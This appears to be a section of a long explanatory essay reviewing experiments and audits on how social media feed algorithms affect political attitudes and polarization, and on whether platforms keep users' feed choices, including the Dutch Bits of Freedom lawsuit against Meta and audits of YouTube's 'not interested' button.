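Someone who watches a lot of videos about immigration has a taste for the subject, but she may want either more immigration or less. That political opinion is about what is true or should happen in the world, rather than what she wants to watch. Researchers can't infer it from her viewing logs, so they have to ask her.

A feed can change what a user likes to see without changing her political opinions. She acts on her taste in content every time she scrolls, and the recommender adjusts to what she does, but her opinions also depend on her party, her family, television and the price of groceries. Even a post that corrects her on a fact may not change her position. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes experiments by Yamil Velez and colleagues in which people updated their beliefs fairly readily, but their attitudes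 changed mainly when the belief was closely related to their reason for holding the attitude. If someone cares about inflation because she thinks lower inflation boosts consumer spending, an argument about spending will change her attitude more than one about the strength of the dollar.

A feed can also change people's opinions about a subject they have shown no interest in. Someone who scrolls past forty posts about crime without opening any of them may still end the month thinking crime is more important than he did before.

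People also hold some political views more firmly than others, so researchers in these trials ask separately about party loyalty, issue priorities, current events and feelings toward the other side. Participants rate their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Political scientists call this kind of hostility affective polarization, and it can rise or fall while opinions on policy stay the same.

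### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The first large trial took place around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compares Facebook and Instagram users who got a chronological feed for about three months with users who kept the platforms' usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from the lead researcher's university.

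The change of feed increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, people also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, and that untrustworthy content rose because Meta's ranking normally demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. People spent much less time on both platforms, but the surveys showed no significant change in how far apart people were on the issues, in affective polarization or in political knowledge.

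Neither of two companion trials on Facebook detectably changed polarization. One removed reshared posts, which greatly reduced the political news people saw and left them knowing less about the news. The other cut posts from like-minded sources by a third.

Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research. The academics chose the questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, notes that experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration but rarely get it. Researchers therefore ran the later trials without it.

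Participants agreed to join the study but did not ask for a chronological feed. The new feed gave more weight to the accounts and friends they had chosen to connect with, and less to the posts they tended to click on. Both are revealed preferences, so the trial replaced one kind of reinforcement with another. The drop in time spent shows that people found the new feed less compelling, but, as with the bowl of chips in the two-self model, it doesn't show that they valued it less.

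### How much the null result rules out

"No significant change" can mean that there was no effect or that the effect was too small for the trial to detect. Cunningham (2023), an economist, calculated how small an effect the Meta trials could have detected. The trials' estimates for affective polarization had a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations over the past 40 years, or nearly 0.03 a year. The trials could therefore have missed an effect as large as the average yearly rise.

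The surveys also came, on average, about a month and a half into the treatment, and each trial changed individuals' feeds but not those of their friends and families. Facebook had already cut back partisan content before the trials began. Allowing for all this, Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such a trial would measure. If the true effect in the trial was 0.03 standard deviations, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6, or about a quarter to just over half of the 40-year rise.

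That multiplier is a rough guess, and Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarization had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and other countries show no consistent increase. These are better reasons for doubt than the trials, which were too short to settle the matter.

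### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trial tested only the effect of removing an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing and adding one. In 2023 X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without involving the company.

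The researchers used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month, and randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or chronological feed. The treatment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Of these, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one. Within each group, about half had to switch feeds and the rest kept the one they had. The design therefore contains two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

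Most participants kept to their assigned feed. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89 per cent were on the correct one. In the full sample, 85 per cent said they had used it always or most of the time. The main results compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they complied, and correcting for non-compliance made little difference. About a fifth of participants dropped out before the final survey, with slightly more dropouts among those who had to switch feeds, but Gauthier and colleagues found that this did not explain the results.

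| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Effect of turning on (points) | Effect of turning off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |

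(Rounding accounts for the small mismatches.)

All four effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. The second row shows the average of a score from 0 to 1 for how much each person prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. A rise of 4.7 points could therefore come just as easily from many people moving one issue up their list as from one person in 21 adopting the Republican agenda.

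The effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 point to about 10. Turning the algorithm on moved Gauthier and colleagues' combined index of all the policy and current events questions 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21.

Turning the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05. This estimate is more precise than the one for turning the algorithm on because the group was three times as large. An equal and opposite effect of 0.12 would have shown up clearly.

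The researchers combined party loyalty and affective polarization into another index, which moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations in either direction. People gave more priority to immigration or thought worse of Zelensky without becoming measurably more Republican or more hostile to Democrats. The X and Meta trials therefore had similar results on affective polarization and differed only on narrower, more topical opinions.

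The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but it would make sense if people mostly accept messages that fit their existing views. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo describes the result as a change in specific positions within established political identities.

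### Accounts that outlast the algorithm

To find out why only one direction mattered, Gauthier and colleagues used the browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Posts averaged about 2,800 likes in the chronological feed and 13,200 in the algorithmic one. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same, at 32.0 and 33.0 per cent. The feeds differed most in who was posting. News organizations accounted for 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed but 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic one, while political activists accounted for 21.5 and 27.3 per cent.

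Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the algorithm was amplifying whatever got attention, which at that time happened to be conservative content. If so, opinions shifted as a by-product of ranking for engagement. The trial can't distinguish this from a deliberate tilt, since both would put the same posts in the feed. Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform, which is some evidence that Musk's preferences don't explain everything.

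After participants turned the algorithm on, their follows of conservative political activists rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Those who turned it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, 15 of them conservative, and all accounts post equally often. She turns on the algorithm and follows another 12 conservative accounts that it shows her. If she then returns to the chronological feed, she still follows those 12 accounts, so 27 of her 112 accounts are conservative, as are about 24 per cent of the posts she sees, up from 15 per cent. The researchers found a similar difference when they compared participants' chronological feeds. The share of conservative posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the trial on the algorithm than for people who had not, an increase of 60 per cent.

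This could reconcile the two trials' results. Meta's participants had already spent years with ranked feeds when the researchers switched their feeds to chronological order. If the ranking had influenced whom they followed, much of that influence would have remained in the chronological feed, and removing the ranking for seven weeks or three months would change little. The X trial could measure the effect of first exposure because a quarter of its participants had been avoiding the algorithm.

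However, Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the opinions persisted by comparing two different groups of people. They did not follow anyone from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back again, so they did not observe persistence directly. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more often. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also differ in personality and might react more strongly to its content. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this.

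The evidence about followed accounts also comes from only 556 people, who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see which accounts they followed. The explanation may also fit Facebook less well than X, because many Facebook connections are relatives and old classmates, whom people presumably did not find through a recommendation.

Gauthier and colleagues find further support in studies that paid people to leave Facebook, which also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. One 2018 study reported a fall in political polarization. But Cunningham points out that the largest contribution to that fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Neither of the study's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly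 either, so the study is weak support for the mechanism.

A more precise test would turn the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off for another seven. Half of the participants would also unfollow every account they had added during the first period. If opinions returned to their starting point only in that half, the followed accounts would be the cause of the lasting change. If the change persisted in both halves, people would probably have been persuaded in a way that no longer depended on the feed.

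The results come from one platform, X, during one summer, and X has changed its algorithm many times since. The participants were also regular users, so the trial doesn't show how the algorithm affects new users.

### What the participants on X had chosen

X's default was the algorithmic feed, so the 1,206 people on the chronological feed had chosen it. The trial openly asked some of them to switch for $2.50, and they agreed. If X switched them without asking, it would be overriding their choice, whether or not their political views changed.

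Participants' new follows are harder to classify. Random assignment shows that people followed conservative activists they would not otherwise have followed, and the feed did not prompt them to consider whether they wanted to. This meets the literal definition of an override. But each person pressed the button, and a conservative who discovers a writer she enjoys is much like a listener who discovers a song she loves. The algorithm served her existing preference and probably strengthened the opinions that went with it, so this is reinforcement in both the weak and strong senses. An independent with no settled view of Ukraine is a less comfortable case. He may have wanted entertaining posts and come away with a different opinion of Zelensky, which he had not asked for.

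European law requires very large platforms to offer a recommender option that does not rely on profiling. If accounts that people followed because of the algorithm still shape their feeds after they turn it off, that option protects someone who chooses it on her first day much better than someone who chooses it after five years.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two whole feeds changes hundreds of things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed only one kind of post in the feed. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

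The researchers' browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model identified the political posts. The model checked each one for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing, and they made up about 10.6 per cent of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

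The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the remaining seven, the software moved polarizing posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
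| Change in exposure to polarizing posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the trial | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes after the trial with about three years of the national trend. Removing nearly all the polarizing posts from view warmed people's feelings about as much as adding a quarter more cooled them. A few extra posts may do disproportionate harm, especially since the software picked ones that matched the participant's own politics. The similarity in size may also be a coincidence, because the plausible range for each effect after the trial runs from near zero to more than 4 degrees.

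The effects on anger and sadness did not last until the survey taken a day after the treatment ended. The warmer feelings may have faded soon after that survey too. The researchers detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts. But the group that saw fewer polarizing posts reposted 0.46 per cent of posts, compared with 0.74 per cent in its control group. This difference is large in relative terms, so a bigger trial might well find lower engagement.

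Piccardi and colleagues' experiment changed participants' feelings in a week, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found no change after seven. This may be because both of X's own feeds contain many hostile posts, so switching between them is a weaker version of what Piccardi's team did. Piccardi's team also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, in the months before an election, and paid them to use X daily on a computer.

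About 74 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience. "We didn't remove anything," the co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University, because removal might raise concerns about censorship. The intervention was a nudge because every post stayed available, but it did not challenge users' preferences, since people cannot reflect on a change they have not noticed. A platform that did this without consent would be quietly steering people's feelings about their opponents.

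It is less clear whether moving hostile posts down would override anything participants had chosen. No participant had asked X for such posts, and the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that engagement-based ranking had itself pushed them up, so moving them down partly undoes an earlier influence. A platform could easily turn the change into a challenge to users' preferences by showing a line such as "12 hostile political posts moved lower today" with a button to restore them.

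### Six months with five other rankings

A much longer experiment used the same kind of browser extension across Facebook, X and Reddit. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of which they had selected through a competition among researchers. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people.

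Averaged over all five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own party as well as warmer toward the other. The Meta trials could have produced the same effect without it being statistically significant, because 0.027 is just inside their margin of error of 0.03.

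Two of the five rankings had significant effects individually. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved down insults and outrage (−0.042 standard deviations). The other added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics (−0.044). The trial could not establish that either was better than the other three, whose estimates were all in the same direction.

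A third ranking, called Challenging Stereotypes, replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions or conservatives took liberal ones. These posts gave readers a reason to reconsider their view of the other party, but the software didn't tell them that it had removed other posts to make room, or why. A platform that wanted only to challenge readers' views could add such posts with a short explanation and leave the rest of the feed in place.

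People's reported experiences of social media worsened by 0.064 standard deviations with this ranking and by 0.068 with the added news, compared with an average of 0.038 across all five interventions. Stray and colleagues suggest that being contradicted can be unpleasant and that the software may have removed posts people valued. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, for reasons the researchers don't know.

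The effects on opinion are tiny, and the evidence for them is only moderately strong. The average effect on polarization, one of ten main outcomes, barely reached statistical significance, and news knowledge, empathy and support for political violence did not change. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants presumably kept seeing their ordinary feeds on their phones. A platform that changed the feed on every device would probably have a larger effect.

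### Turning down the loudest accounts

All these interventions except the chronological feeds depend on someone deciding which posts are good or bad. Another approach is to limit how much of the feed a few accounts can occupy. If 5 accounts each post 20 times a day and 95 accounts each post once, the 5 produce 100 of the day's 195 posts. A chronological feed would give them just over half the space, and an engagement-based ranking might give them more if their posts provoke people.

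William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues tested a feed on Bluesky that gave less weight to extreme users who post a great deal. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the trial. The team recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third was the reweighted feed, called "diversified extremity".

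The engagement-based feed showed people roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Kellogg Insight at Northwestern's business school, puts the post-election increase for political posts alone at 57.3 per cent. The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based feed, and after the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

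The trial measured what people believed about others, rather than their own tastes or opinions. Users of the engagement-based feed overestimated how much the people in their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the university's two accounts contradict each other on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. Kellogg's version fits better with Brady's explanation that toxic posts attract angry replies, which lead readers to conclude that everybody disapproves.

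Such beliefs could eventually affect what people say and how they vote, but over eight weeks the engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so a typical participant probably learned about one side's hostility toward the other.

The two accounts also differ on whether the new feed judged content, which matters for classifying it. Kellogg Insight says it did not and only evened out the volume of different voices. According to Northwestern University, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the fall in toxicity was partly the result of a design choice, as it was when the Twitter auditors broke ties in favour of civil posts.

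The feed departs in one respect from what users had asked for. A person who follows an account that posts 20 times a day has, in a sense, chosen to see all 20 posts, and the feed shows her fewer. But probably few people mean to ask for every post when they press "follow". She might only have wanted to know what the account's owner thought about the election. Bluesky lets people choose among feeds, so a live service could describe this one plainly and let her decide whether to use it, which would make it a challenge to her previous feed.

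### When everyone's feed changes

Each of these trials changed the feeds of scattered individuals and asked them what they thought. A feed could also divide the public into separate audiences without greatly changing any one person's answers. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) studied that possibility with a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then switched everyone in the simulation to a chronological feed.

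Engagement fell modestly, but in every month of the data, simulated users also spread their attention over more politicians and outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. A survey of individual attitudes would not have detected these changes. In the same model, interventions that taught users to be more careful about misinformation barely changed the separation between camps.

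The model holds fixed what politicians and journalists post, although they would presumably adapt to a new ranking. It also assumes that people only retweet accounts they retweeted the month before. This rules out the discovery of new accounts, which Gauthier and colleagues think gives the algorithm its lasting influence, so the model's estimate of how a chronological feed would affect a population that has used the algorithm for years may be wrong. A trial could address both problems by changing the feed for whole towns or universities and comparing them with others, but it would require the platform's help.

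## Audits, surveys and court records on whether platforms keep users' choices

Those trials measured what happened when researchers chose people's feeds. People also choose their own feeds, and anyone can then check whether the service keeps to the choice. If a user asks an app for posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, and the next morning the app opens with its own selection again, the app has overridden her choice. Unlike most overrides, this one can be established by comparing records of what she asked for and what she got, without guessing what she would otherwise have done.

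### A feed that switched itself back

Facebook and Instagram always opened with Meta's own feed, even if the user had previously selected a different one, according to Bits of Freedom (2025), the Dutch digital rights group that took Meta to court over it. The apps did this in the Netherlands until January 2026. Users who chose the alternative also lost direct access to features such as direct messages. The group says Meta has a commercial reason to steer people back, because its own feed is where it can show the most ads based on their interests and behaviour.

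Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, describes how the dispute reached court. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator. Meta refused Bits of Freedom's demands, talks failed, and Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order.

The case turned on three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, from a civil society project on digital policy, summarises them:

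- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling, meaning predictions about a user drawn from their personal data.
- Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred option directly and easily, on the screen where the content appears.
- Article 25 bans "dark patterns", which are designs that mislead users or wear down their choices.

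Article 27(3) matters because a platform could otherwise satisfy Article 38 with a chronological feed that users cannot find. Neither article specifies how long a choice must last, so the judge had to infer it from the phrase "preferred option" and the purpose of the law.

According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), the court reasoned that users who select the chronological feed have probably thought about it. The app returns them to the profiled feed when they open the comments or close the app, although neither action is a decision to go back. To keep the chronological feed, they have to choose it again every time they use the platform normally. The judge found it plausible that this causes "choice fatigue", and held that it interfered significantly with users' autonomy and was a dark pattern.

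"Plausible" is a modest standard, so the judge did not need an estimate of how many people had given up. Nobody had to prove that Meta meant to tire its users out either, because the DSA's explanation of dark patterns covers practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

Whether the option was easy to reach depended on the screen.

| Screen | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
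| Home | Direct switch on iPhone and web; hidden on Android | Only through a menu on another screen |
| Comments | Direct switch | Direct switch |
| Reels (short videos) | Hidden, or visible only after swiping | No non-profiled feed at all |

The judge accepted only the direct switches. Users could search for videos on Facebook's Reels, but the judge did not accept a search page as a substitute for a recommender.

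On 2 October 2025 the judge gave Meta two weeks to keep a user's choice when she moved around the platform or restarted the app, and to put the non-profiled option within easy reach on the screens that had failed. These orders mainly protect people who already know what they want. The judge refused to make Meta label screens "Profiled" or show pop-ups with further information. Those measures would have brought the service closer to challenging users' preferences, by telling people who had never thought about their feed that they had an alternative.

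### Meta's arguments

Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October, because the matter would no longer be urgent. It also argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out in *Ineffective by design* that an order with that end date and that delay would never have taken effect. Meta also said the question was for the European Commission and other regulators, not national courts. Fabbri thinks this is legally wrong, since private lawsuits are one of the ways to enforce the DSA. But he agrees it is odd that the first ruling on the subject came from a lawsuit when the Commission had issued no guidance on how such controls should work.

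Meta appealed and asked for the orders to be suspended until the end of January 2026. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), Meta argued that the changes affected the core of both systems, had to meet privacy and security rules, and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. The judges gave it until 31 December 2025. They accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk, and noted that the orders were meant to produce a lasting change, not just one for the election.

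They issued that decision on 28 October, the day before the vote. Bits of Freedom had sued partly to change feeds before the election, and although it won on that point in court, the win had no practical effect.

Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the original order and six days past the extended deadline. Those 96 days were about half the minimum time Meta had told the first judge it would need. According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026), most Dutch users got a chronological feed of posts from the friends and organisations they follow, which stays on once they choose it.

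The court heard the appeal in the main case on 26 January. By then Meta had withdrawn four of its eight grounds of appeal, including its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. Bits of Freedom (2026) says Meta did so one working day before the hearing. The remaining grounds were about urgency and the two-week deadline.

Fabbri takes this to show that Meta never engaged with whether its controls worked. That goes a little too far, because Meta had filed substantive objections before dropping them from its urgent appeal. It told the judges that it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings. Meta may have dropped the objections because they were weak, or it may just have been saving them for a court with more time to hear them.

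On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) held that the case was still urgent after the election because it concerned an alleged ongoing violation and users' freedom to gather information. The court no longer had to decide whether two weeks had been enough, because the suspension already implied that it wasn't.

Bits of Freedom lost some points too. It argued that a small "v" beside the words "For You" did not show Instagram users clearly enough that they could switch feeds, but the judges thought people would recognise it as the usual arrow for a drop-down menu. They also declined to rule on the features that disappear when someone leaves the profiled feed, because the group had never attached a claim to that complaint. This leaves a considerable gap, because a platform could keep a user's choice and still make the chosen feed so inconvenient that she gives it up.

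### The penalties

The first judge set a penalty of €100,000 for each day or part of a day on which Meta failed to comply fully, up to a maximum of €5 million, which Meta would reach in 50 days. Bits of Freedom asked for a maximum of €100 million. The appeal judges raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, or 100 days of penalties. They cited Meta's financial position and how quickly it could reach the old maximum.

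Both figures are maximums, and neither judgment finds that Meta owes any particular sum. The amount could still be substantial, because about 4 per cent of users were not due to see the changes until mid-March, while Meta dealt with bugs. The judges called this a small percentage but a significant number of people. If every day from 1 January to 15 March counted as a failure, the total would be €7.4 million, which is between the old maximum and the new one. Whether those days count and whether the higher maximum applies to them retroactively are separate legal questions.

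### How far the rulings reach

Baneke, Mandrescu and Wolters (2025) discuss the case as the first successful collective civil claim under the DSA in the Netherlands. The rulings came from summary proceedings, in which a judge quickly gives provisional relief, so full proceedings could reach a different result. The appeal judges, for instance, found it only "provisionally sufficiently plausible" that users would understand the "v" symbol. The Court of Appeal confirmed the orders without re-examining the DSA violation, which Meta had stopped contesting, so only the first court tested Bits of Freedom's main argument.

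The orders also apply only in the Netherlands, and courts in other countries may read Article 27(3) differently. In March 2026, Bits of Freedom complained that Meta was still breaking the law elsewhere in Europe.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could become an important precedent across the EU, while a ruling for Meta could let it restore the feeds it uses in the other member states.

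### Checking that Meta complied

Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in August, describes months of testing to check whether Meta had followed an order to keep users' choices, with help from users, technical experts and other organisations. Two months after many users had received the changes, at least 4 per cent still had the old interface. Meta also regularly tests different versions of the same screen on different groups, so an unexpected screen could have been one of these experiments, a bug, or a sign that Meta had carried out the order for only some users.

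Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta now appears to comply with all the orders, although the two sides still disagree about whether it did so on time. The group's account doesn't include the number of tests or failures. But as Meta's opponent in the case, the group had a strong incentive to report a violation, so its conclusion is more convincing than the same statement from Meta would be.

### Buttons that ask for less

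Pressing "Not interested" has a less clear meaning than choosing between two feeds. A viewer who presses it on a video of a street fight might be rejecting that video, the channel or all videos of people getting hurt, and the service has to guess which.

*Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested how YouTube responds when users reject videos. The 22,722 volunteers used browsers that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Mozilla then used a model trained on human judgements of similarity to count how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

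The group that sent no feedback is the baseline, since YouTube might have stopped recommending street fights anyway. The calculation is

share prevented = 1 − (unwanted videos with feedback ÷ unwanted videos without it)

Mozilla measured the share of unwanted videos each control prevented by comparing people whose button worked with people whose button did nothing. Pressing "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent, pressing "Dislike" 12 per cent, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, and pressing "Don't recommend channel" 43 per cent.

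YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is reasonable, since a viewer who rejects one video may still want similar ones, but it is a weaker answer to viewers who wanted to block a whole topic and had no button for that.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, a later audit by Liu, Wu and Resnick, used automated accounts instead of volunteers and reached a very different figure. Each account watched many videos on an assigned topic until the topic filled more of its home page, then repeatedly used one method to remove it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. Nothing the accounts did had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was already playing.

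Differences in how the button was used help explain the two results. The automated accounts pressed it persistently and had only the history the researchers had given them, whereas real viewers press it occasionally, between hours of watching, and have years of history. The second audit suggests that YouTube's software can act on the instruction, and the first suggests that it seldom does so in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44 per cent did not know that the button existed.

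Whether a failed "not interested" request counts as an override depends on how clear the request was. If a channel reappears after the viewer has pressed "Don't recommend channel", YouTube has ignored a clear instruction. If a vaguely similar video appears after the viewer has pressed "Not interested", YouTube may just have misjudged what the viewer wanted to avoid. Mozilla's percentages combine both cases, so they are a better measure of how well the buttons work than of how often YouTube overrides users' requests.

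### The effort of leaving a category

Most people who lose interest in something never press a button to say so. They start choosing other things, and the recommender takes some time to adjust. In his work on Amazon's book recommendations, Jonathan Rystrøm tries to measure how much users have to do before it adjusts, using a quantity called the barrier to exit.

The measure is a person's total activity in a category between the point when their ratings show that they favour it and the point when their ratings show that they have left it. In an invented example, two readers move from thrillers to history. One rates 3 more thrillers before her record shows that she has left, and the other rates 12, so the second reader had the higher barrier. If the typical total rises over the years, changing category has become harder, at least by this measure.

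Rystrøm found that barrier to exit, a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences, had risen over time for the Amazon users he studied. This is consistent with the worry that better personalisation holds people to their old tastes, but the data are book ratings, not the recommendations Amazon showed. A reader may rate more thrillers because Amazon kept suggesting them, because she was enjoying them, or because she already owned them. Amazon's catalogue and the mix of people writing reviews also changed over those years. The measure also covers only users who did move away from a category, so it would miss a reader whom the recommendations had kept on thrillers permanently.

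In a cleaner version, researchers could give pairs of new accounts the same history, switch one account in each pair to a different category, and count how many choices it took before most of the recommended books came from that category. They could then repeat the test, telling the system "I've stopped reading thrillers" at the start, to find out how much effort an explicit instruction saves.

### Requests in the user's own words

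In 2026 Facebook and Instagram offered controls that let users write, in their own words, what they want to see more or less of. This removes much of the ambiguity of the "Not interested" button, although the interviews with Bluesky users showed that people often leave out something important when they first describe what they want.

It also raises a question that was mostly hidden when users only had buttons, which is how to interpret viewing that contradicts a request. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples writes "less celebrity gossip" on Monday morning, then watches six gossip clips in a row at midnight on Thursday. She may have changed her mind, or she may be doing exactly what she wrote the request to prevent.

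Whether a request to see less of something keeps working can depend on a calculation that users don't see. Suppose a service ranks by the probability of a click, which it estimates at 0.60 for gossip and 0.30 for documentaries. A user asks for less gossip, so the service multiplies every gossip score by 0.4. Gossip drops to 0.24 and documentaries come first. If the service later raises its estimate for gossip to 0.80, the adjusted score becomes 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32, and gossip ranks first again. Her request is still in the settings, but it no longer keeps gossip below documentaries.

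By the Dutch judge's reasoning, opening another section of an app is not a decision to give up the feed one has chosen. Similarly, watching a clip is not a decision to withdraw a request. The comparison is imperfect, because watching six gossip clips is some evidence of whether someone wants gossip, while opening Reels reveals nothing about which feed they want. None of the Dutch rulings deals with typed requests.

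A service could instead treat the request as a fixed rule and leave out gossip until she cancels it. That respects what she wrote, but holds her to it even after she has forgotten writing it. Or the service could ask her: "You asked for less gossip but have been watching some. Do you want to keep the request?" This would replace a silent override with a challenge. Breakfast would be a better time to ask than midnight, because in the two-self model the person answering at midnight is not the one who wrote the request. The service should also ask rarely, since a prompt after every lapse would produce the same choice fatigue that the judge objected to.

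Auditors can test, without access to the code, whether a platform keeps users' choices. They could set up pairs of accounts with the same history and the same written request to avoid certain material, have one account in each pair watch that material for a few evenings, and compare how quickly it returns to each feed. The difference would show how much weight the platform gives to a request once a user's behaviour contradicts it.

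### How many people want a different feed

These controls matter more if many people would use them. In YouGov's 2026 poll of Americans, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent chronological ones.

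The poll can't show whether people come to like the algorithm once they know it well, because it compared different people at one point in time. People who enjoy algorithmic feeds probably spend longer on them, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's taste changed. Heavy users may also follow so many accounts that a chronological feed has become unmanageable for them.

The split helps explain why companies and the public can disagree about what users want. If a fifth of people spend four hours a day on social media and everyone else spends half an hour, a company that judges its feed by time spent gives each heavy user eight times the weight of anyone else. The chronological feed leads by 20 points when every person counts equally, but by only about 5 when people are weighted by those hours.

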